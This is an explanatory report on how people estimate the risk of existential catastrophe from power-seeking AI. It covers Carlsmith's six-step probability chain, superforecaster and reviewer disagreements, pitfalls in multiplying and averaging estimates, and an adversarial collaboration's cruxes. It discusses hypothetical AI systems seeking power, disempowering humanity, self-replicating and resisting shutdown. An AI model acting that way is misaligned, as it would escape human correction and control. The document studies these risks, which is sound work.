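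Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, made a much more detailed calculation for AI in 2021. It concerns systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from having power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. Since power helps with almost any goal, he worries that such systems would seek it in ways nobody intended.

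Carlsmith split the danger into six steps, all of which must happen by 2070, and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened. Superforecasters later estimated the same probabilities. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* gives their median answers from May 2023.

| Step | Carlsmith, 2021 | Product so far | Superforecasters, 2023 | Product so far |
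|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has lost power for good | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
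| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith put only 40% on safe systems being much harder to build than dangerous ones. He expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances, but he thought that testing, limits on what systems can do and developers' fear of liability might keep most dangerous ones out of use. He also put 40% on the damage growing into a total loss of human power. He reasoned that a trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and that a disaster on that scale could lead to bans and international agreements.

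The product is 5.1%, and he would have added a percentage point or two for cases that don't quite fit the steps. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His note announcing the change gives no new figures for the steps, but small changes to them would produce the increase. If the first two steps were certain, his other figures would give 10%. So a reader who accepts those other figures, and thinks progress since 2021 has made it almost certain that people can and will build such systems, should roughly double his original estimate.

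His figure is for existential catastrophe, not extinction, because none of the steps requires everyone to die. Estimating extinction would need a seventh step, the probability that such a catastrophe kills everyone. If, for example, that probability were one half, his original 5.1% would imply about a 2.6% chance of extinction.

### Small changes in the steps

Multiplying makes the answer very sensitive to its inputs. The table gives the product when every step has the same probability.

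| Probability of each step | 3 steps | 6 steps | 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 7% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 28% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 54% |

Few people can tell whether they are 80% or 90% sure of a claim about the coming decades, but multiplying six steps together gives 26% if each is 80% likely and 53% if each is 90% likely. When Carlsmith tried low and high figures for his steps, the product ranged from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He took this as a reason not to put much weight on the number.

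titotal notes that errors compound in this way whenever someone multiplies many uncertain values. If the errors are independent, the results tend to spread over several powers of ten. A single figure like 5% hides that spread, which is why the forum writer Froolow later repeated the calculation with ranges of answers for each step.

### What reviewers and superforecasters answered

Open Philanthropy invited reviewers of the report to give their own probabilities. In its instructions, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, it warned them that some claims were imprecise and asked for only a loose sense of their views. Twelve reviewers gave overall estimates, with a median of about 3%, not far from Carlsmith's 5%. But the estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, so the highest was almost four million times the lowest.

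Comparing the estimates step by step shows where people disagree. The lowest estimate, from the philosopher David Thorstad, is about 230,000 times lower than Carlsmith's. Thorstad was more confident than Carlsmith that the systems would be possible by 2070. But he put the chance that safe ones would be much harder to build at 0.1%, and the chance that a trillion dollars of damage would grow into a total loss of human power at 0.5%. Carlsmith put both at 40%, so these two steps account for a factor of 32,000 in the difference.

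The superforecasters came through Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's forecasting project. They first answered alone, then questioned one another on a shared platform and updated their answers. Their median estimate for the whole chain was 1%. They thought it twice as likely as Carlsmith did that people would have strong reasons to build such systems and would find safe ones much harder to make (42% against 21%). But given all that, they put the combined chance of the remaining steps at only 0.5%, against his 25%. They therefore disagreed with him mainly about whether people would contain the damage, and much less about whether dangerous AI would arrive.

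Part of the gap comes from a difference in values. The superforecasters gave only a 40% chance that permanent disempowerment would count as an existential catastrophe, while Carlsmith gave 95%. He regards this as largely an ethical question, on which a forecasting record carries little authority. Replacing their 40% with his 95% would raise the product of their medians from 0.2% to 0.5%.

That product is also only a fifth of the 1% that the superforecasters gave for the whole chain. Each forecaster could still have been consistent, because the product of the medians can differ from the median of each person's product. Suppose three forecasters judge two steps. Ann gives 10% to both, Ben gives 20% and 90%, and Cara gives 90% and 20%. Their products are 1%, 18% and 18%, so the median product is 18%. But the median for each step is 20%, and multiplying those medians gives 4%.

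Other answers from the same project are harder to reconcile. The superforecasters put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 at 40%, but the chance of the systems that Carlsmith describes at 80%. The definitions differ, though Carlsmith wonders whether they differ enough to explain the gap. If general intelligence did arrive by 2070, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from losing control of it by 2200. Multiplying that by 40% gives 2.4%, more than twice their answer for the six steps. The later deadline or the different wording may explain the difference.

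Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat in response to the superforecasters' lower figures. He had read their arguments and found few of them persuasive, and he doubted how well their forecasting record applies to such distant questions. He had also expected their figures to be lower than his. But he accepted that if higher figures would have made him more worried, lower ones had to make him less worried. Under the rules of probability, nobody can consistently expect a piece of evidence to raise their estimate whichever way it turns out.

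### Do long chains give answers that are too low?

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver estimated Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at 2%. According to titotal, Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive, gave him a 50% chance at each and multiplied the probabilities. Trump won the nomination, and Silver later acknowledged that the reasoning had been wrong.

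Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, a blog post by Jeff Kaufman (jefftk, 2016), quotes his account and then disputes parts of it. Yudkowsky's main complaint is that when people estimate the chance of each stage, they don't properly suppose that the earlier stages have happened. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably much stronger than anyone thought at the start, so the chance of surviving the sixth should be well above 50%.

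A simple example, with invented numbers, shows how much this can matter. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of surviving each stage, or weak, with a 10% chance. Before the race, the chance of surviving any particular stage is 50%, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. But the candidate's real chance of surviving all six is

½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.1⁶ ≈ 27%

The chance of surviving the next stage is 82% after one success and 89% after two. Someone who kept answering 50% would get a result 17 times too low. Yudkowsky adds that people find it hard to raise their estimates this much after a success they are only imagining.

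He also thinks that because people avoid extreme probabilities, anyone can make an event look unlikely by listing more stages. Soares applies this to Carlsmith's report. A person who wants to seem reasonably uncertain will give each step about 50%, so the result for n steps will be near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Soares notes that Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and suspects that the number of steps produced it.

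That coincidence is weak evidence, since many sincere estimates would also fall between 1.6% and 12.5%. Soares's own answers are stronger evidence. For a three-step version of the argument he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. His quick answers to the six-step version multiply to 69%, although he was trying to avoid the fallacy. Daniel Kokotajlo, another reviewer, gave an overall estimate of 65%, but his answers to the six steps multiply to 44%. Both already thought long chains were misleading, so their answers can't show how large the effect is for other people.

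One of Carlsmith's answers is a three-step version of his estimate, with figures of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also multiply to about 5%. He deliberately made the two versions agree, so the match is better evidence that his beliefs are consistent than that the length of the chain had no effect. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (Carlsmith, 2021), he also argues that treating a claim as a single step can hide how many things it requires. Replying to Soares, he gives an example where the probabilities should be multiplied, that of someone who wins the lottery and is then struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark.

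He also suggests making any hidden common cause a step of its own. Silver, for example, should have asked directly how likely Trump was to be an unusually good campaigner. Carlsmith finds it harder to name such a cause for AI. The difficulty of making AI safe has little obvious connection with when powerful AI arrives or how well governments respond. His best candidate is that people like Yudkowsky might be right about AI in general, which would make several steps more likely at once.

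Kaufman defends the method more broadly. To estimate what share of visitors will buy something, businesses routinely multiply the shares who get through each stage, and he says this works much better than guessing the final share directly. That is a fair point, but a business can measure each stage on thousands of customers, which nobody can do for the steps in Carlsmith's chain. Kaufman also asks for more examples of the method succeeding or failing, since Yudkowsky had offered only two failures, one of them Kaufman's own estimate of the chance that doctors could revive people frozen after death.

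People can also make the opposite mistake and fail to multiply when they should. With ten independent locks and a 90% chance of opening each, the chance of opening all ten is only 35%. Van Gelder (2016), in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, suggests that Yudkowsky's point may help explain this mistake. In everyday life, success at one stage often makes success at the next more likely, so people may be used to situations where simple multiplication would mislead them.

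### Other routes, and steps to survival

A chain gives the probability of one route to disaster. Carlsmith acknowledges that his product is a lower bound even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI. A developer might release a dangerous system by accident, for instance, or build one out of scientific curiosity with no strong incentive. He also leaves out people who use AI to do harm deliberately. The full calculation is

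P(catastrophe) = P(all steps happen) × P(catastrophe if they do) + P(some step fails) × P(catastrophe if one does)

Carlsmith's chain gives the first term of this sum. His figures imply a 95% chance that at least one step fails. If AI still had a 5% chance of causing catastrophe by other routes in those cases, the total risk would nearly double, to about 10%. He thinks the missing routes add much less than that, at least for power-seeking AI, because nearly every such scenario he knows of involves strong incentives and a hard safety problem.

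Listing more routes can make the estimate too high. If a forecaster names six independent ways for AI to kill everyone and gives each a cautious-sounding 10%, the chance that at least one happens is 47%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this reverse of Yudkowsky's problem. Someone reluctant to give very low probabilities will conclude that disaster is likely if the list is long enough.

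Soares also asks what has to go right for humanity to survive. In his example, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, making AI safe is fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and work on it competently. Someone trying to sound suitably uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival and a 77.5% chance of disaster. Soares made up these figures to show that the same cautious habit can produce a low estimate of risk if disaster requires every step, or a high one if survival does.

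Carlsmith found the comparison helpful but objected that humanity could survive without meeting all three conditions. It might have less than 20 years and still survive, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. If people had an even chance of surviving when one of the conditions failed (another invented figure), the risk would fall from 77.5% to about 39%.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the report, raised a related concern about the number of developers. If 20 companies and governments could build dangerous AI, and each had a 95% chance of never releasing it, the chance that all of them would hold back is only 36%. But that figure treats their decisions as independent. A cheap and reliable safety method or a treaty would help all 20 at once, so multiplying the chances that each developer holds back can mislead in the same way as multiplying the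 chances of Silver's six stages.

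## Averaging conflicting estimates and finding why they conflict

Carlsmith's reviewers gave estimates that differed by a factor of up to four million, and neither surveys nor tournaments have brought experts much closer together. Someone who has to act on such estimates can combine them into one number or try to find out why they differ. Combining them is easy, but the result depends heavily on the rule used.

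### Three rules, one set of answers

Suppose five forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.1%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 50%. Their mean is 12.8% and their median is 3%. A third rule, the geometric mean of the odds, turns each probability p into odds of p/(1 − p), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and turns the result back into a probability:

(0.0010 × 0.0101 × 0.0309 × 0.1111 × 1)^(1/5) ≈ 0.0322

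0.0322 / 1.0322 ≈ 3.1%

The rule uses odds because the same calculation on probabilities would give extinction 2.7% and survival 84.5%, which don't add up to 100%.

Changing a single answer shows how differently the rules behave.

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original five | 12.8% | 3% | 3.1% |
| 50% becomes 99% | 22.6% | 3% | 7.5% |
| 0.1% becomes 0.0001% | 12.8% | 3% | 0.8% |

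The 50% answer contributes 10 of the mean's 12.8 percentage points, while the lowest answer hardly affects the mean. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the outer answers are. The geometric mean is sensitive to extremes at both ends, and a single answer of 0% makes it zero, whatever the other answers are.

Each rule suits a different explanation of why the forecasters disagree. The mean is right if exactly one of the five has the correct view of AI and we have no idea which. The geometric mean makes sense if all five are estimating the same quantity and each is off by a random factor, so that an answer ten times too high is as likely as one ten times too low. The median needs only the weaker assumption that forecasters are as likely to be above the right answer as below it, and it is also less affected by typing errors and joke answers.

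### When averaging helps

For squared error, the benefit of averaging follows from a simple identity:

squared error of the mean = average squared error of the forecasters − variance of their forecasts

If humanity survives to 2100, the five forecasters' squared errors will average 0.052, but the squared error of their mean forecast will be only 0.016. The mean can never do worse than the forecasters do on average, and its advantage grows with their disagreement. It can still do worse than most of them, and in this case four of the five would beat it. Averaging is a good choice only for a reader who can't tell which forecaster is best, because it protects them from relying on a bad one.

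Averaging estimates reduces error only to the extent that people make different errors. Suppose a typical forecaster is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. If the errors are independent, the geometric mean of 100 forecasts will typically be off by a factor of only 1.3. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the figure used for the language models above, it will typically be off by a factor of about five. People who estimate the risk from AI often rely on the same books and earlier surveys, so averaging their answers may reduce error only slightly, and it won't reduce any bias they all share.

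An average can also be too low. Suppose two forecasters both start at 1%, and each then finds a separate piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 10%. Each piece multiplies the odds by 11. Someone who had both would multiply the odds by 121 and get 55%, yet all three rules give 10%. If the two had instead found the same piece of evidence, 10% would be correct. The published estimates are the same in both cases, so choosing the right rule requires knowing what evidence each forecaster had.

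### Froolow's simulation

Froolow's 2022 essay "Dissolving AI Risk" applied these ideas to Carlsmith's chain of steps. Froolow entered it in a competition run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker that offered prizes for arguments that would change its own probabilities. Froolow gathered other people's estimates for the steps, then had a computer draw a value for each step from the range of answers and multiply the values to produce one synthetic forecast. The computer repeated this many times.

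The geometric mean of the odds across all the runs was 1.6%. The forecasts were heavily skewed, with 33.2% below 1% and 7.6% above 35%. Froolow took this to mean that we may well live in a world where the risk is very low, but have a small chance of living in one where it is very high.

The ordinary mean of the same runs was 9.65%, six times the headline figure and close to the Future Fund's own estimate of about 9% by 2100. To see where such a gap comes from, suppose a chain has two steps, and for each step half the respondents say 10% and half say 90%. The possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their median is 9%, the geometric mean of their odds gives 12.5%, and their mean is 25%. Averaging the answers to each step and multiplying gives the same 25%, since each step averages 50%. A simulation that draws the steps independently shows the spread of the products but doesn't change their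 mean, so the low headline figure came from the choice of average.

One reader objected that the ordinary mean is the right one for making decisions. For example, a game might pay $80 for a win and cost $20 for a loss, with the chance of winning equally likely to be 1% or 49%. Someone who plays many such games will win a quarter of them and gain an average of $5 a game. The geometric mean of the odds gives a 9% chance of winning, which implies an average loss of $11, so a player who relied on it would turn down a good bet. The reader accepted the geometric mean for pooling several people's estimates of one quantity, but wanted the ordinary mean for any uncertainty that remained.

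Froolow conceded that the choice of average decided whether the essay should change the fund's betting odds, and only weakly preferred the geometric mean, because the simulated figures came from people's forecasts. Froolow's main point was that no average can replace the whole spread of figures. Froolow said that acting on an average can be like ordering trousers with 1.97 legs because that is the average number of legs per person.

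The objection is right about bets. Froolow's point about the spread is harder to judge, because the same risk can be split up in many ways. A 10% risk could be an even chance of 1% or 19%, or a 10% chance that disaster is nearly certain and a 90% chance that there is almost no risk. The difference matters if someone can find out which case is real, or if a safety programme would help in one case and be useless in the other. Froolow's spread comes from disagreement among respondents, which might reflect something about AI that researchers could discover, or only that some people are more pessimistic than others.

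### Two camps, eight weeks

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify evidence that would change their minds, to look for the causes of disagreement. Eleven of the 22 participants were "skeptics" who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT, and nine of them were superforecasters. The other eleven were "concerned", mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well.

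*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the institute tried to fix the XPT's thin debates. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp. They summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might settle their disagreement. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

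Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition was narrower than usual, covering extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A future in which AI ruled over billions of people would not necessarily count.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
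|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

After eight weeks, the most worried skeptic still gave a lower estimate than the least worried member of the concerned group. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, not because of anything the skeptics had said.

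At the end, each camp listed the other's best arguments, and the lists closely matched what the other camp had written about itself. So the two sides had probably heard each other, although some participants still complained of being misunderstood. Participants in other adversarial collaborations also often keep their beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, about 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave an answer too complicated to classify.

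### How the cruxes were scored

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, most of them about events by 2030. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each, and four that took about an hour each. For every question, participants estimated the chance of a yes and the chance of catastrophe if the answer was yes. The organisers could combine these with each participant's overall estimate to calculate the chance of catastrophe if the answer was no.

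Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question by its value of information, meaning how much a participant could expect to improve their log score on catastrophe by learning the answer. If p is the current estimate and q the estimate after the answer, one answer is worth

D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The question's value is the average of D over the answers yes and no, weighted by how likely each answer is. The most valuable possible question would be whether the catastrophe itself happens.

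In their example, Alice puts the risk at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. She would raise her estimate to 28% if this happens and lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't. Learning the answer has a value of 0.0104 to her, compared with 0.50 for knowing whether the catastrophe will happen, so it gives her about 2% of what she could possibly learn. Even the concerned group's better questions reached only roughly this level.

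The table shows median answers for five of the questions. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may not be exactly consistent with each other.

| By 2030 | Concerned: chance of yes | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Skeptics: chance of yes | Skeptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator finds that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
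| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

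For each camp, the most informative question about 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. For concerned participants, those people were alignment researchers, whose opinion made no difference to the median skeptic. For skeptics, they were superforecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that participants planned to copy their peers. They think participants more likely assumed that people who reason as they do would change their minds only if there were good evidence.

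Several popular topics were uninformative for the median member of each camp, including whether the US would require AI to be tested before release and whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year.

The skeptics' updates are small partly because their initial estimates are so low. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or higher. A person that confident will find almost every question uninformative, whether or not the confidence is justified.

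### What the best crux would settle

The question about replication and shutdown was the most likely to bring the camps together. It asks whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models have all three abilities. It was the best available crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant.

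The organisers ranked the pairs by how much the question would reduce their disagreement. The middle pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael, answered as follows.

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current risk estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

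To calculate the expected gap, the organisers needed a single probability of a yes, so they took the geometric mean of the pair's odds, which gives 22.2%. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than now. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement by its effect on log scores. On that scale, learning the answer is expected to close 5.35% of the gap, which they convert to 1.2 points.

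Blake and Yael would move closer together only if the answer was no, because Yael would then worry less. A yes would push them further apart. Yael doesn't expect her estimate to change on average, since she sees a 31.5% chance of a yes, which would raise it to 30.5%, and a 68.5% chance of a no, which would lower it to 19.4%. Weighted by those chances, the two average to her current 22.9%. The expected narrowing arises because the calculation also gives some weight to Blake's view that a yes is unlikely. So even the best crux mostly tests whether Yael is too pessimistic about the next few years, and would reveal little about what would happen if she were right.

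These conditional forecasts are also unreliable. One question was whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. Concerned participants' median estimate of the risk if this happened was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent an hour. The second figure was below their overall estimate, so disasters that had raised their estimate in the shorter exercise lowered it in the longer one. Individual answers in the longer exercise ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants also tended to say that new AI policies would hardly change their minds, but several then lowered their estimates that spring because policymakers were paying attention.

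### The cruxes in late 2026

Most of the questions stay open until 2030, but the one about mathematics has apparently been answered. It covered the Collatz conjecture, Hilbert's unsolved problems and the unsolved Millennium Prize problems, and in November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both the Hilbert and Millennium lists. Both groups had thought such an achievement unlikely, but it does little to settle their disagreement, because their answers from 2023 imply that neither should change its view of the risk much. The median concerned participant would have put the risk at 20% after a yes and 23.8% after a no, and the skeptics' figures for the two outcomes differed by 0.02 percentage points.

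The answer to the question about alignment researchers currently looks more likely to be no than yes. The five researchers are Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. Christiano, Soares and Nanda all warned publicly about the danger in September 2026, and a yes would require at least one of those three to say that their estimate had halved. The median concerned participant said they would become more worried if the answer is still no in 2030. The skeptics' estimates would stay the same, so the gap between the two groups would widen.

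The replication question is harder to judge. AI agents can work alone for far longer than they could in 2023, so they are more likely to have some of the necessary skills. But the answer is yes only if an evaluator concludes that models can do all three things in realistic conditions, including successfully resisting attempts to switch them off, and success at long software tasks doesn't show that they can.

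Governments have also not enforced an international pause in AI development, and investment in AI has not collapsed. Either event would have reassured the concerned group.

### Agreement about the next thousand years

The camps' estimates were much closer when the organisers asked about a longer period and a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and average wellbeing below 4 on a ten-point scale.

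| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The medians imply a 40% chance of a very bad outcome within a thousand years for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. (The skeptics' figures add up to more than 100% because they are separate medians.) The Forecasting Research Institute presents this as evidence that the two camps differ less about the long run. They do, but most of the convergence comes from counting disasters that people survive. The concerned group's estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the skeptics'. Including the wider set of outcomes, with the same deadline, reduces the ratio to less than five, and extending the deadline to 3023 reduces it to 1.3. This doesn't show that the camps would agree about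 extinction given enough time.

They also agreed that AI would probably outperform people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The median skeptic gave this a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Skeptics expected a long tail of important tasks to need people, and robots to lag behind software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would build powerful AI by 2100 and not use it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

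A reader commenting on the institute's summary pointed out that the question about replacing humans is unclear. It might cover people who follow the advice of AI systems that faithfully serve them, or who gradually merge with machines. The reader mostly shared the concerned group's estimates but thought extinction perhaps a fifth as likely as some extremely bad outcome.

The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, and the skeptics gave 2%. Members of each group also disagreed with one another about how such growth would affect the risk. Across the two groups, ten participants said it would raise the risk, eight said it would lower it and four saw no effect. Some saw such growth as evidence that AI was dangerously capable, and others thought it would mean people had learned to control AI.

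### Do experts know the arguments?

The skeptics in the collaboration had studied the case for AI risk at length, but many AI researchers have not. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked people who work on AI how familiar they were with ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, which underlies Carlsmith's worry that AI systems with almost any goal would seek power and avoid being switched off.

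Of the experts surveyed, 63% had never heard of the term or knew it only by name. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but that can't be right if 37% knew at least a little about it. A third were equally unfamiliar with the alignment problem. The respondents least familiar with these concepts were also the least concerned.

Field finds two clusters of belief. People in one see AI as a controllable tool, and tend to think that it will have no goals of its own, that we can always turn it off, and that others exaggerate the risk of catastrophe. People in the other see advanced AI as an agent that may develop a drive to preserve itself. The clusters overlap. 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

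Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at the NeurIPS conference, and only 111 replied. Most of the safety researchers came from a single AI safety fellowship. They made up about 9% of the sample, and their average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered those questions. Because they knew the terms and were far more worried than everyone else, even a handful could strengthen the link between familiarity and concern.

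The link also doesn't show that learning the arguments makes people worried, because people who are already worried may go looking for them. An expert can also understand the idea of an AI that resists shutdown without knowing the jargon. Technical terms can be unfamiliar in any field, and 41% of the same respondents knew little or nothing about Markov random fields, a standard tool in machine learning. In the much larger AI Impacts survey, the median answer varied little with how much researchers had thought about the subject. Ignorance of the arguments may explain why some experts dismiss the danger, but it can't explain the doubts of the skeptics who spent 80 hours on the arguments and changed their estimates by only 0.02 percentage points.

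### Evidence, starting points and trust in argument

A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann narrows the possible explanations for disagreement. According to *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, perfectly rational people with the same starting probabilities must agree once their current estimates are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Real people are not perfectly rational, and it is doubtful that they start with the same probabilities. But the theorem implies that when informed people keep disagreeing, they must have started with different probabilities, doubt one another's reasoning, or reason badly.

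Differences in evidence look like the weakest explanation for the two camps' disagreement in 2023. The camps exchanged arguments for two months, and each expected that even the answer to the best question about the next seven years would leave most of the gap in place. This explanation is still possible, because the decisive evidence may arrive after 2030, and the organisers never asked what participants would think if several such questions were resolved in the same direction.

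Different starting assumptions explain the disagreement better. Skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for a very long time. Concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Such differences can persist even after both sides see a lot of the same evidence. In odds, the concerned participants' 20% is about 208 times the skeptics' 0.12%. Suppose both camps saw evidence they agreed was 100 times as likely if catastrophe was coming as if it was not. The skeptics would rise to 11% and the concerned participants to 96%, and their odds would still differ by a factor of 208. Both would probably then support drastic action, though, so people can agree on policy long before they agree on a probability.

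The camps also trusted different kinds of reasoning. Many skeptics regarded extinction as the end of a long chain of unlikely events, and distrusted untested theories. Many in the concerned group thought survival needed a long list of things to go right, as Soares had argued about Carlsmith's report. The question about a theoretical solution to alignment seems to capture this difference. Both groups gave a yes a 5% chance, but a yes would cut the concerned group's median to 2% and leave the skeptics' at 0.1%. However, the skeptics' estimate may have stayed the same because they thought killing everyone was too hard for AI, whether or not alignment was solved, rather than because they distrusted theory.

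In practice it is hard to separate a person's starting assumptions from their trust in argument, because anyone who finds the theoretical case convincing will start with a higher estimate. The organisers also chose people who disagreed strongly, so their stubbornness may not be typical of experts with milder views.

How best to combine the two camps' estimates depends on why they disagree. The geometric mean of the odds for 20% and 0.12% gives 1.7%, which would be reasonable if both camps were making random errors about the same quantity. If one camp's view of the world is roughly right and the other's isn't, the ordinary mean of 10% is a better summary, but only for someone who thinks each camp is equally likely to be right. A reader who gives the concerned camp a one-in-ten chance of being right should arrive at 2.1%, but needs a reason for choosing that chance.

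## Checking forecasters against what has happened

A better track record would be one reason to trust one camp over the other. The XPT asked about extinction, but also about events with much nearer deadlines, and by mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of its 172 questions. Many later predictions about AI have also turned out right or wrong, including some by people who give high estimates of the danger.

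### Thirty-eight answers from the XPT

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored forecasts on 38 questions about AI progress, nuclear and biological weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. Superforecasters scored almost exactly the same as experts forecasting in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could easily produce. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of tournament participants.

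The institute also compared participants' forecasts with two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the recent trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule also gives human extinction a probability of zero, which would look accurate every year until extinction happened. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Weak evidence suggests that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

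Both groups expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the result AI achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
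| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were also surprised, but less so. On a typical question, they had given the actual result about three times the probability that the superforecasters had. Multiplying the probabilities for all four results gives a ratio of about 65, but this assumes that the results were independent. The same advances in language models produced all four, so they are closer to one surprise than to four.

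Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. This may help explain why the two groups' overall scores were so close.

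### Accuracy and views on extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute also divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on short-range questions and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. More accurate participants were neither more nor less worried. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This weakens a common argument for preferring the superforecasters' 0.38% to the AI experts' 3%. In this tournament, the better forecasters did not give lower estimates, so their accuracy is not a reason to lower one's own. Nor were the superforecasters more accurate than the experts overall. The same result weakens the case for dismissing worried people as poor forecasters.

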